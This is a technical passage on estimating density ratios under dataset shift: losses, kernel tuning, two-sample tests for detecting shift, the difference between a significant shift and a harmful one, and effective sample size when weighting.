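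Researchers disagree about which emphasis works better. Hines and Miles simulated 2,000 people with 20 characteristics each, some of them treated, and weighted the treated people to represent everyone. The usual method estimates each person's probability of treatment and divides by it, so small probabilities cause the same trouble as small values of p̂. Hines and Miles measured how far the weighted average outcome was from the average computed with the true weights. The true average outcome was 1. Over 100 repetitions, the median difference was 0.82 for the usual method with a neural network, 0.27 for uLSIF and 0.25 for KLIEP.

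Neural networks that fitted log r directly did better still. Their difference was 0.078 with squared error, 0.045 with the Kullback-Leibler loss, 0.039 with the logistic loss and 0.034 with Itakura–Saito. The losses ranked in the same order with boosted trees. Hines and Miles suspect that squared error overfits the largest ratios, and they recommend the logistic or Itakura–Saito loss where that is a concern. In a milder experiment, where 95% of the ratios lay between 0.82 and 1.21, the choice of loss had no clear effect. Dividing two kernel density estimates gave the smallest bias in that experiment, although the neural networks estimated the ratio more accurately.

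Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, argues instead for penalising errors more heavily at large ratios, which matter most in many applications. None of the classic losses does this, so he designed one with F″(t) = exp(2t) and used the resulting weights to choose settings for 11 methods of adapting neural networks to new data. Over 484 tasks with product reviews, motion sensors and images, his loss was among the best in 56% of the comparisons he tabulates, against 23% for kernel uLSIF and 13% for logistic regression. The gains in accuracy were small. In the most favourable set of results, average accuracy was 78.9% with his loss, 78.1% with uLSIF and 77.4% with logistic regression.

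Zellinger changed the form of the model along with the loss. His estimated ratio is half the logarithm of twice the model's output, which compresses large values, whereas the neural networks of Hines and Miles exponentiate their output, which magnifies them. His results therefore don't show that his loss would help a model like theirs. Changing the loss can also reduce the error only so far, since *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on the ratio's error that apply to every loss in a closely related family.

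### Choosing the kernel width and the regularisation

A narrow kernel produces a ratio with a spike at each deployment input, and a wide one flattens real differences. The final model's validation error is a biased guide for choosing the width, because the validation examples come from the training distribution. Correcting the bias requires weights, which themselves depend on the width.

Cross-validation on the ratio's own loss avoids the circularity and needs no labels. For uLSIF, the team splits both samples into, say, five parts, fits r̂ on four and computes J on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and keeps the combination of σ and λ with the lowest average J. For KLIEP, the score is the average of log r̂ over held-out deployment inputs, and higher is better. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues split only the deployment inputs, which are usually plentiful, so they don't have to divide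 a small training sample.

J equals half the average squared error of r̂, minus a constant, so the difference in J between two candidates is half the difference in their average squared errors. In the Gaussian example with unlimited data, J is −0.5 for a constant ratio of 1, −1 for 1 + x, −1.25 for (1 + x)²/2 and −1.36 for the true ratio. In practice the team doesn't know the lowest possible value, so it can use J to rank candidates but not to show that the best one is good enough.

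uLSIF has a further advantage in leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one training input and one deployment input at a time. Removing one input changes H very slightly, and a standard matrix identity gives the new solution from the old one. Kanamori and colleagues can therefore compute the whole score for about the cost of a single fit.

### The original comparisons

The papers that introduced KLIEP and uLSIF tested them in nearly the same way. The first test used 100 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, with up to 20 independent features. The training inputs followed a normal distribution, and the mean of one feature shifted from 0 to 1 in deployment. The error from dividing kernel density estimates rose sharply with the number of features, while the errors of KLIEP, uLSIF and logistic regression stayed much lower. Kanamori and colleagues found uLSIF about as accurate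 as logistic regression and 5 to 10 times faster, including cross-validation. KMM did poorly when its kernel width was set to the median distance.

The second test used nine regression and classification datasets with 100 training examples and 500 deployment inputs. The researchers rescaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and picked one feature at random. They always accepted an input for the deployment sample if that feature was at least 0.5, but accepted it with only a 4% chance if the feature was 0.1. They then trained a kernel model with the estimated weights. The table gives its test error relative to the same model trained without weights, averaged over 100 runs per dataset.

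| Method | KLIEP paper | uLSIF paper |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Divided density estimates | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| KMM | 0.98 to 1.20, depending on σ | 1.17 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| uLSIF | – | 0.96 |

Weighting with the best methods lowered the error by about 5%, and weighting with the others often raised it. The ranking also varied between datasets. On ringnorm, the divided density estimates reduced the error to 0.87, while KLIEP reduced it only to 0.99.

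These results are weak evidence against domain classifiers. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues fitted logistic regression to Gaussian kernel features, although in their first test logistic regression on the raw inputs could have represented the ratio exactly. The samples were also tiny by current standards, and neither paper tried boosted trees or neural networks.

### Theory and software

The classical guarantees need assumptions that real shifts may violate. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, prove that when KLIEP uses fixed features, its error relative to the best ratio those features can represent shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of each sample. With kernels centred on the deployment inputs, the rate is slightly slower. The proofs assume that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, which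 excludes the Gaussian example.

*Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) uses a kernel version of uLSIF and proves that its error tends to 0 as the sample grows and λ shrinks with it. The proof assumes that the true ratio belongs to the space of functions the Gaussian kernel generates. All functions in that space are bounded, so the theorem again does not cover the Gaussian example.

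Recent methods keep the objectives or the constraints and change the model. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) train a neural network to output the ratio. They require its average to be 1 over the training inputs and can also require chosen feature averages to match, as in KMM. They report lower classification error in deployment than with no weights or with classical direct methods. They also show that squared error is a reasonable target because the bias in the weighted loss is at most √E_p[(r − r̂)²] · √E_p[ℓ²]. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) keeps the features fixed and replaces the constrained fit with an eigenvalue problem, which also has a closed-form solution.

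uLSIF remains a common default. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) used it to weight data from private employment agencies for Japanese labour statistics. The project chose it for its speed and reliability and rejected KMM because it knew of no method for setting the kernel width. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), which evaluates decision rules with data from several domains, runs uLSIF through the Python package densratio_py. Hines and Miles provide another Python package, densityratios, that fits any of their four losses with boosted trees, neural networks or kernels.

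In R, the package densityratio covers most of the classical methods. *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* (Volker, 2026) documents its functions for uLSIF, KLIEP, KMM and dividing one density estimate by another. Another function, lhss(), searches for a few combinations of features in which the samples differ and estimates the ratio on those alone. By default, kliep() tries ten kernel widths with five-fold cross-validation and uses up to 200 kernel centres. The package's version of KMM also fits a function on kernel centres, so unlike the original, it can use cross-validation and assign weights to new inputs. To estimate r, the deployment sample goes in as the "numerator" and the training sample as the "denominator"; swapping them estimates 1/r.

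### When to fit directly and when to use a classifier

uLSIF suits data with a modest number of numeric features, especially if the team must estimate the ratio many times. One example is a test that shuffles the two samples and refits the ratio hundreds of times. KMM is worth considering when the team needs weights only for its training examples and cares most about matching averages.

A domain classifier is usually the better choice for images, text or tables that mix numbers and categories. Gaussian kernels depend on distances between inputs, and pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of scene. A neural network can learn suitable features, and boosted trees handle categories and variables on different scales with little preparation. The team can also combine the approaches by fitting uLSIF to a network's embeddings.

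If both approaches are feasible, the team can compare them by computing J on held-out data. J can be computed for any estimate of the ratio, including a classifier's odds corrected for sample size. However, its first term contains squared weights, so a few held-out training inputs with very large weights can determine the result. If the ranking changes from one split to the next, the training data probably contain too few examples where the ratio is large, and changing the estimator is unlikely to help.

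## Testing for shift with the estimated ratio

Since an estimated ratio is never exactly 1, a two-sample test reduces the fit to a single number, the test statistic, and compares it with the values that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed when nothing has changed. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons in which nothing has changed. A test's power is the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ.

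### The accuracy of the domain classifier

If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance at telling which one an input came from. The classifier two-sample test, for which researchers usually cite Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, is based on this fact.

1. Take equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and split each sample in half at random.
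2. Fit the domain classifier to the first halves.
3. Guess the origin of every input in the second halves, choosing "deployment" when the estimated ratio is above 1.
4. Compare the number of correct guesses with the binomial distribution for that many coin tosses.

In the Gaussian example with m = 0.5, the best classifier predicts "deployment" above x = 0.25, halfway between the means. Its accuracy is Φ(m/2) = Φ(0.25) = 0.60, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the team observes this accuracy on 200 held-out inputs, 100 from each sample. Without shift, the accuracy would have mean 0.5 and standard deviation √(0.25/200) = 0.0354. The observed accuracy is 0.10/0.0354 = 2.83 standard deviations above chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

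Samples of this size will not always give such a clear result. At the 5% level, the ideal classifier would detect this shift about 85% of the time, and a classifier with an estimated boundary would detect it less often.

Comparing the domain classifier's accuracy with a coin toss requires samples of equal size. With 9,000 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, a classifier that always guesses "training" is right 90% of the time. A practical drawback, pointed out in *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021), is that the team has to train a new domain classifier for every new batch of deployment data.

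The binomial distribution also assumes independent inputs. If 200 road scenes come from ten car journeys, the classifier may recognise a journey that has scenes in both halves, and the test will count up to 20 nearly identical scenes as separate evidence. The team should keep each journey in one half and treat journeys, not scenes, as the units of the test.

### Why fitting and testing need separate data

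Suppose the team skips the split and measures accuracy on the same inputs it used to fit the classifier. A deep decision tree can memorise the origin of all 200 inputs and reach 100% accuracy. The binomial test would then strongly reject the hypothesis of no shift, whether or not a shift had occurred.

The first is the split described above. Because the team fits the classifier without the held-out inputs, the test can treat it as a fixed function. The false-alarm rate is therefore correct however badly the classifier overfits, although overfitting reduces the test's power. Splitting also leaves only half of the data for fitting the classifier and half for testing.

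The second is a permutation test, which uses all the data for both. The team computes the statistic, shuffles the labels that record each input's origin, repeats the whole fit and computes the statistic again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the original) / (B + 1).

The shuffled samples contain no real shift, but the estimator overfits them just as it overfits the original samples, so the comparison is fair. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

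"The whole fit" includes every choice that depended on the origins. KLIEP and uLSIF usually place their kernels on deployment inputs, so each shuffle needs new kernel centres from its own shuffled "deployment" sample. If the team chose the kernel width by cross-validation, it should repeat that step for each shuffle.

A common mistake is to fit the ratio once to all the data and then shuffle the labels without refitting. Overfitting then inflates only the original statistic, so a test with a flexible model will nearly always indicate a shift, even when there is none. Shuffling without refitting is correct only on inputs held out from the fit.

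Cross-fitting gives every input a held-out prediction, but the five classifiers share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the binomial p-value is approximate. A permutation test that repeats the cross-fitting for every shuffle accounts for this dependence.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used a related method to set the alarm threshold. They randomly split the training data 100 times, tested the parts against each other, and took the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the threshold. This corrects tests that are too cautious, for instance because they combine many correlated comparisons. A team can reuse the threshold for later batches.

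### The average log ratio

Accuracy ignores how strongly each input points to its origin, since ratios of 1.01 and 50 both lead to the guess "deployment". The average log ratio over the deployment inputs,

T = (1/n_q) Σ_j log r̂(x′_j),

uses this information. It estimates the KL divergence of deployment from training, which is m²/2 in the Gaussian example, or 0.125 at m = 0.5.

A theoretical reason to use the logarithm is that n_q·T, computed with the true ratio, is the log of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the deployment inputs are under q and under p. When both densities are known, a test based on the likelihood ratio has at least as much power as any other test with the same false-alarm rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) applies this reasoning to domain classifiers. A classifier's odds give the density ratio,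 so a statistic built from its probabilities approximates the likelihood-ratio test, while accuracy is a more indirect measure.

To obtain a p-value, the team fits r̂ on one half of the data, computes T on the other half, and shuffles the labels showing which sample each held-out input came from. When m = 0.5 and T uses the true ratio with 100 held-out inputs from each sample, T lies on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean of its shuffled values, compared with 2.8 for accuracy. For small shifts of a normal mean, the accuracy test needs about 57% more held-out inputs to match the power of the average log ratio.

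Computing T on the same data used to fit r̂ can make noise look like a shift. Suppose there is no shift, and the team fits a log r̂ that is linear in 20 features to 100 inputs from each sample. The fit maximises T, and for k features the maximum averages roughly (k/2)(1/n_p + 1/n_q), which here is 0.2. That is larger than the true divergence of 0.125 for a shift of m = 0.5. A permutation test that refits r̂ after each shuffle would also produce values around 0.2, so the original result would not look unusual.

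For models with a fixed number of parameters, large-sample theory can replace the shuffles. *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* derives the estimator with the lowest large-sample variance for a family of divergences that includes KL. Its simulations support using the theory with finite samples.

The logarithm also makes T sensitive to very small ratios. One deployment input with an estimated ratio of 10⁻⁶ contributes −13.8 to the sum. Among 100 inputs, it lowers T by 0.138, enough to cancel the divergence at m = 0.5. The team should therefore choose a lower limit for r̂ before it looks at the held-out inputs. The limit is necessary for uLSIF regardless, because its estimate can equal 0.

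### The Pearson divergence and the least-squares test

A least-squares fit leads to a different statistic, the Pearson divergence,

PE = ½E_p[(r(x) − 1)²],

which is half the variance of the ratio over the training distribution. At m = 0.5 it is 0.142. Expanding the square and applying the reweighting identity gives PE = ½E_q[r(x)] − ½, so one estimate is half the average of r̂ over the deployment inputs, minus ½.

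Another estimate is −J(r̂) − ½, where J is the uLSIF objective without its penalty. With unlimited data and m = 1, this gives 0 for a constant ratio, 0.5 for 1 + x, 0.75 for (1 + x)²/2 and 0.86 for the true ratio, so a model that is too simple underestimates the shift. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) shows that this estimate converges faster in large samples, although the shorter formula can be more accurate in small ones.

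The least-squares two-sample test, which Sugiyama and others proposed in 2011, is a permutation test on the Pearson divergence (PE). It fits uLSIF to estimate PE, then repeatedly shuffles which sample each point is assigned to and refits. Hundreds of refits are practical because uLSIF has a closed-form solution.

The result depends on which sample's density is in the numerator. Suppose the training inputs follow N(0, 1) and the deployment inputs have the same mean but twice the variance. The Pearson divergence of deployment from training is then infinite, because the ratio grows too quickly in the tails. If the samples are exchanged, the divergence is 0.08. Sugiyama and others ran the test in both directions and kept the smaller p-value. This misses fewer shifts, but it can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 10%, because either test can produce a false alarm.

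Yamada and colleagues measured both kinds of error on ten small classification datasets with 19 to 100 inputs per sample. For the no-shift case, they split the examples of one class into two samples. To create a shift, they replaced half of one sample with examples of the other class. They compared the least-squares test with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the average kernel features of two samples. Kernel mean matching weights examples to reduce this same distance. They also tried a flatter "relative" ratio, which cannot exceed 2 because its denominator is an equal mixture of the two densities. The table shows their results at the 5% level, averaged over the ten datasets.

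| Test | False alarms | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| Least-squares, ordinary ratio | 9.6% | 45.8% |
| Least-squares, relative ratio | 7.4% | 42.2% |

Some of the extra detections therefore come from a looser threshold. On individual datasets, the gap can be much larger than the threshold would explain. On the banana dataset, MMD missed 80% of the shifts and the ordinary least-squares test missed 10%. On the diabetes dataset, MMD missed slightly fewer than the least-squares test. A team that tests both directions can double the smaller p-value, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% but loses some power.

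Other ratio estimators can replace uLSIF in this test. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (2024) uses its own estimator. The resulting p-values fall as sample size increases when the two distributions differ, but stay large when the distributions are the same.

### A test needs the ordering, weights need the values

A badly calibrated ratio can still give a good test. Doubling every log ratio makes the weights wrong, but it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or any guess about which sample an input came from, so the accuracy test is unaffected. The permutation test on held-out log ratios is also unaffected, because the test statistic doubles for the shuffled data as well as the original.

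Adding a constant to the log odds affects accuracy because it moves the boundary between the two guesses. With m = 0.5, moving the boundary from 0.25 to 1.25 lowers the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.56. Moving it to 2.25 lowers the accuracy to 0.51, and on 200 inputs z falls to 0.4. The AUC stays at 0.64, which is 3.4 standard deviations above the 0.5 expected by chance with 100 inputs from each sample.

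The conformal classifier test, first released in 2025, relies on this property. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) converts a classifier's scores into ranks. The main version compares each held-out deployment input with a freshly drawn set of k held-out training inputs. The input's rank is the share of that set with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the observed ranks with the uniform distribution.

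This version's false-alarm rate is exact for any sample size and any score, even a random one, provided that the held-out inputs are independent draws and the classifier has not used them. The test needs many held-out training inputs, though they do not need task labels. With 1,000 deployment inputs and k = 50, it needs 50,000 of them.

A second version compares every deployment input with one shared set of training inputs and tests whether the average rank, which is the AUC, differs from ½. This version needs no more data than the ordinary classifier test, but its p-values are exact only in the limit of large samples. It also requires scores that rarely tie, which rules out heavily rounded, clipped or nearly constant scores.

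The guarantee of power also requires that two random inputs seldom have nearly equal true ratios. Under this assumption, Bansal and colleagues prove that the average rank loses at most an amount of order ε^(2/3), where ε is the root mean squared error of the estimated ratio (which they define as p/q, the inverse of the ratio used here). The weather example violates the assumption, since the ratio takes only two values and 68% of pairs of deployment scenes have exactly equal ratios. The main version would still have the right false-alarm rate there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its power.

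In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues checked a generative model that reconstructs galaxy images from distorted observations. They added an adjustable bias to the model and tested whether its samples differed from the correct distribution. Then they degraded the classifier by moving its parameters partway towards random values. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm at the 5% level in 50 test sets.

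| Bias in the model | Classifier | Accuracy test | Shared set | Fresh sets, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fully trained | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 60% | Fully trained | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| 70% | Fully trained | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% random | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% random | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| 100% | 95% random | 6% | 16% | 2% |

With only 50 test sets, differences of ten points could be due to chance, but the advantage in the middle rows is larger. The conformal tests also had more power than the accuracy test to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 photographs from blurred, swirled or noisy ones. The last two rows show that the method needs scores that still contain some information about the order.

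A small p-value from any of these tests therefore does not show that the weights are right. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) develops permutation tests for that separate hypothesis.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the best-known comparison of shift detectors on images, *Failing Loudly*. They used the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 images. In some simulations they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and zooming them, or by making small adversarial changes designed to fool a model. In others they removed images of one class, which changes the label proportions, and sometimes altered images as well. They gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images and averaged the results over five random splits.

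Their domain classifier was a ResNet-18, a neural network for images. They trained it on half of the data and applied a binomial test to the other half. The main alternative used the outputs of the team's existing model, which classifies each image into one of ten classes. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the model's probabilities in the two samples. To allow for ten tests, Rabanser and colleagues declared a shift only if at least one p-value was below 0.005. They also applied such tests directly to the pixels, with a correspondingly stricter threshold.

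The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Tests on single pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The domain classifier did worst with few images and narrowed the gap with many. With 10 deployment images, it could train on only five because the rest were needed for testing. The existing model had already learned useful features from at least 40,000 labelled images, so all 10 could be used for testing. The comparison therefore mainly shows how hard it is to train an image network on so few examples, and a classifier that uses a pretrained network's embeddings has much less to learn.

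The ranking was different for tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt simulated ten types of shift in 21 datasets and used random forests both as the models and as the domain classifiers. The domain classifier and tests on single features were among the most accurate individual methods, and a combination of feature tests and output tests was slightly more accurate. They also proved that, for some changes in label proportions, a test on a model's outputs loses sensitivity as the model becomes less accurate.

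### Significance is not harm

With enough data, a test will detect any difference that the classifier can learn, however small. The accuracy test gave z = 2.83 for an accuracy of 0.60 on 200 inputs. An accuracy of 0.51 on 20,000 inputs gives the same z and the same p-value of about 0.002, because 100 times as many inputs shrink the standard deviation by a factor of 10. In the Gaussian example, an accuracy of 0.51 corresponds to m = 0.05. For the model that always predicts 0, with loss x², that shift raises the average loss from 1 to 1.0025, while m = 0.5 raises it to 1.25.

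A large p-value does not prove that nothing has changed. With 200 held-out inputs, the test would detect a shift of m = 0.05 less than 10% of the time. If the classifier is weak, the test can miss a much larger shift.

A confidence interval for the accuracy gives a better idea of the size of the shift. It runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 in the small sample and from 0.503 to 0.517 in the large one. A team that tests every day also has to correct for repeated testing, since at the 5% level it can expect about 18 false alarms a year when there is no shift.

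Even an accurate measure of a shift's size does not measure how much the shift harms the model's performance. In the weather example, the average loss rose only because the model did worse in rain. If its loss were 0.1 in all weather, the ratio and the p-value would be the same, but the average loss would not rise. Rabanser and colleagues detected a real shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but it did not affect their model's accuracy. They also detected a shift that did not affect accuracy when they trained a model on photographs of objects from one side and deployed it on photographs from the other.

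*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) found large shifts both with and without harm to performance in the same application. The study tested a model that compares images of tissue with text descriptions to decide whether the tissue contains a tumour. Images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference. Two other hospitals used different scanners and stains. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each and measured the shift in four ways.

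Both hospitals were far from the reference by every measure. The domain classifier separated them from the reference almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1, compared with 0.5 under no shift. The tumour-detection model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second, even though the second was about twice as far from the reference by one of the distance measures.

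The model's confidence predicted harm better in this case. Guan and Zhou measured how far its predicted probabilities lay from 0.5, and this distance fell at the first hospital and rose at the second. But the 20 batches from each hospital share the same scanner and stains, so the study in effect compares two shifts, too few to establish how well confidence predicts harm in general. Confidence can also fail to reveal harm when a model stays confident on images it misclassifies, as Meghrazi and Li found.

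Earlier work on text had also questioned whether detected shift is a good guide to harm. Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022), in *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, ran more than 2,400 experiments with models that classify how two passages relate, for example as cause or contrast. They argue that standard two-sample statistics do not necessarily track changes in error, since most of them do not take the model into account. They propose a statistic based on training a second classifier to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. If the second classifier cannot do both, the model's behaviour on deployment inputs is largely tied to its behaviour on training inputs. They report that this statistic tracks the change in error more closely, although it too requires the relation between input and label to stay similar.

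Under covariate shift, a team can estimate the harm directly by comparing the weighted and unweighted average losses on held-out labelled training examples. This estimate depends on the values of the weights, so a ratio that was accurate enough to test for shift may not be accurate enough to estimate the harm. If the two hospitals' samples were almost perfectly separable, there would be almost no comparable training images to weight.

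Labels from deployment avoid that problem, and the ratio can help choose which inputs to label first. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an expert label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. If the model does badly on them, the shift may be harmful. In their experiments, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. Because these inputs are the least typical of training, a high error rate on them is a warning sign but doesn't estimate the average error in deployment. To estimate that average, the team also needs labels for a random sample of deployment inputs.

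## Measuring overlap and limiting the variance of the weights

A test for shift becomes more powerful as the training and deployment samples move apart, but weighting needs training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Weights can fail even when they equal the true density ratio, because a few examples may hold most of the total weight. They can also fail because the samples overlap too little for any estimator to learn the ratio. In the extreme case, some deployment inputs lie outside the training support, and no weighting of the training examples can represent them.

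These failures need different responses, because a better estimator may help a team that cannot learn the ratio but will not reduce the variance of the true ratio.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the losses ℓ_i on the training examples are independent, all have variance σ², and are unrelated to the weights w_i. The weighted average Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i then has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². An ordinary average of k independent losses has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective sample size,

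n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

It equals n when all weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n² shows that n_eff/n is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. For the true ratio, the average weight approaches 1 in large samples, and the average squared weight approaches E_p[r(x)²], which is 1 plus the variance of r. That variance is the chi-square divergence χ² (twice the Pearson divergence), so

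n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

In the weather example, E_p[r²] is 0.05 × 4² + 0.95 × 0.84² = 1.47, so 10,000 training images have an effective sample size of about 6,800. In the Gaussian example, E_p[r²] = E_p[exp(2mx − m²)] = exp(m²), so the effective sample size is n·exp(−m²). The table lists this size alongside the accuracy of the best domain classifier, Φ(m/2).

| Shift m | Best classifier accuracy | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
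|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.93 | about 1 |

At m = 0.5, weighting reduces the effective size of the training set by less than a quarter. At m = 3, the effective size falls almost to zero, although the shift is much easier to detect.

The same quantity limits the error of the weighted average. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound that applies to every bounded loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, it implies that the root mean squared error is at most √((1 + χ²)/n), or one over the square root of the effective sample size. With 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.016 at m = 1, 0.074 at m = 2 and 0.90 at m = 3. The last value is almost uninformative because the loss itself only ranges from 0 to 1.

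A change in spread can be worse than a change in mean. If the training variance is 1 and the deployment variance is v, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for normal distributions gives

1 + χ² = exp(m²/(2 − v)) / √(v(2 − v)).

For m = 1, raising v from 1 to 1.5 lowers the effective fraction from 37% to 12%, and lowering v to 0.5 raises it to 44%. When v is 2 or more, χ² is infinite, so the effective fraction keeps falling towards 0 as the team collects more training data.

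Small shifts also add up across features. Suppose 1,000 independent features each shift by 0.1. With any one of them, the best classifier is right 52% of the time, and the effective sample size after weighting is 99% of the original. Because the features are independent, their density ratios multiply, and their squared shifts add up to 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. With all of them, the effective sample size falls to exp(−10) of the original, or about 1 in 22,000, and a classifier is right 94% of the time.

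### The KL divergence gives a smaller requirement

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, argue that sample sizes based on the variance of the weights are often larger than a weighted average needs. They prove that a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of deployment from training. In the Gaussian example, exp(KL) is exp(m²/2), while 1 + χ² is exp(m²). At m = 3, these are about 90 and 8,103.

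By the reweighting identity, 1 + χ² = E_p[r²] = E_q[r], the ordinary average of the ratio over deployment inputs. The exponential of the KL divergence is exp(E_q[log r]), the geometric average of the same values, so it can never exceed 1 + χ². The gap is large when a few deployment inputs have very large ratios. At m = 3, most of E_q[r] comes from inputs near x = 6, although only 0.13% of deployment inputs lie above 6. These rare inputs account for most of the variance, but if the loss is bounded, they barely affect its average in deployment.

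One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples compares two binomial distributions. With 100 independent yes/no features, each "yes" half the time in training and 70% of the time in deployment, the KL divergence gives a requirement of about 3,700 examples, and the variance gives 2.8 million.

The exp(KL) threshold is precise only on a logarithmic scale. If s is the standard deviation of log r over deployment inputs, the required size may be above or below the threshold by a factor of roughly exp(s), or a small power of it. In the Gaussian example s = m, so at m = 3 the factor is 20 or more. A training set of 90, the threshold in this case, would be useless, because half of the deployment inputs lie above 3 and there is an 89% chance that none of the 90 training inputs do. The threshold becomes informative when the KL divergence is much larger than s, as happens with many independent features.

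Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that the sample must grow roughly in proportion to 1 + χ² in some cases, such as an inverse problem with shrinking measurement noise. Their proof requires the variance of r over deployment inputs to stay below (1 + χ²)². In the Gaussian example, that variance is (exp(m²) − 1)(1 + χ²)², so the condition fails once m exceeds 0.83, and the result does not contradict the exp(KL) rate. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, find that 1 + χ² and exp(KL) give the same growth rates, apart from constants, for a method of simulating rare events.

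### An observed effective sample size can be too high

The formula n/(1 + χ²) uses the true distributions, but a team computes n_eff from its training examples. If the sample lacks the inputs with the largest ratios, the calculation omits their weights.

At m = 3, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1.2 for 10,000 training examples, but the value computed from a typical sample would be about 40. The largest input in such a sample would be near x = 3.8, and about 21% of deployment inputs lie above that point. The inputs near 6 that determine the variance occur about once in a billion training examples.

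Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a more extreme case. Suppose there are a million kinds of input, all equally common in training, but one makes up half of the deployment inputs and the rest share the other half equally. The ratio is about 500,000 for that one kind and 0.5 for all others. A training sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no example of that kind. When that happens, every weight is 0.5 and the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible, even though the weighted average leaves out half of the deployment population.

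Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a low estimated variance does not guarantee that a weighted average has converged, though many users take it as a sign that it has. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the two distributions are, but there is no such limit on the sample size needed for an accurate average. The bound on the first sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. The theorem covers only the plain weighted average. They suspect that diagnostics based on normalised weights, such as the effective sample size, have the same flaw, but they have no proof.

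As an alternative, they propose checking the largest weight's expected share of the total, with 1% as a possible limit. In the typical sample at m = 3 this share is about 12%, so the check gives a warning. For the million kinds of input the share is 0.01%, so the check fails to give one.

Unlike someone simulating from a known formula, a team dealing with dataset shift also has a sample from deployment. Since 1 + χ² equals E_q[r], the team can estimate the effective size by averaging the estimated ratio over held-out deployment inputs and dividing n by the result. With the true ratio at m = 3, a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs typically gives an effective size of about 2 for the 10,000 training examples, close to the correct 1.2. In the example with a million kinds of input, half of the deployment sample would have a ratio of 500,000. The problem would also be visible there in the average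 weight before normalisation, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

This check uses the estimated ratio where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare, so it depends on whether the estimator could learn the ratio there.

### When the samples hardly meet

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that domain classifiers usually estimate the ratio well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats (using natural logarithms), but are often severely wrong above that. They call a gap that large a density chasm.

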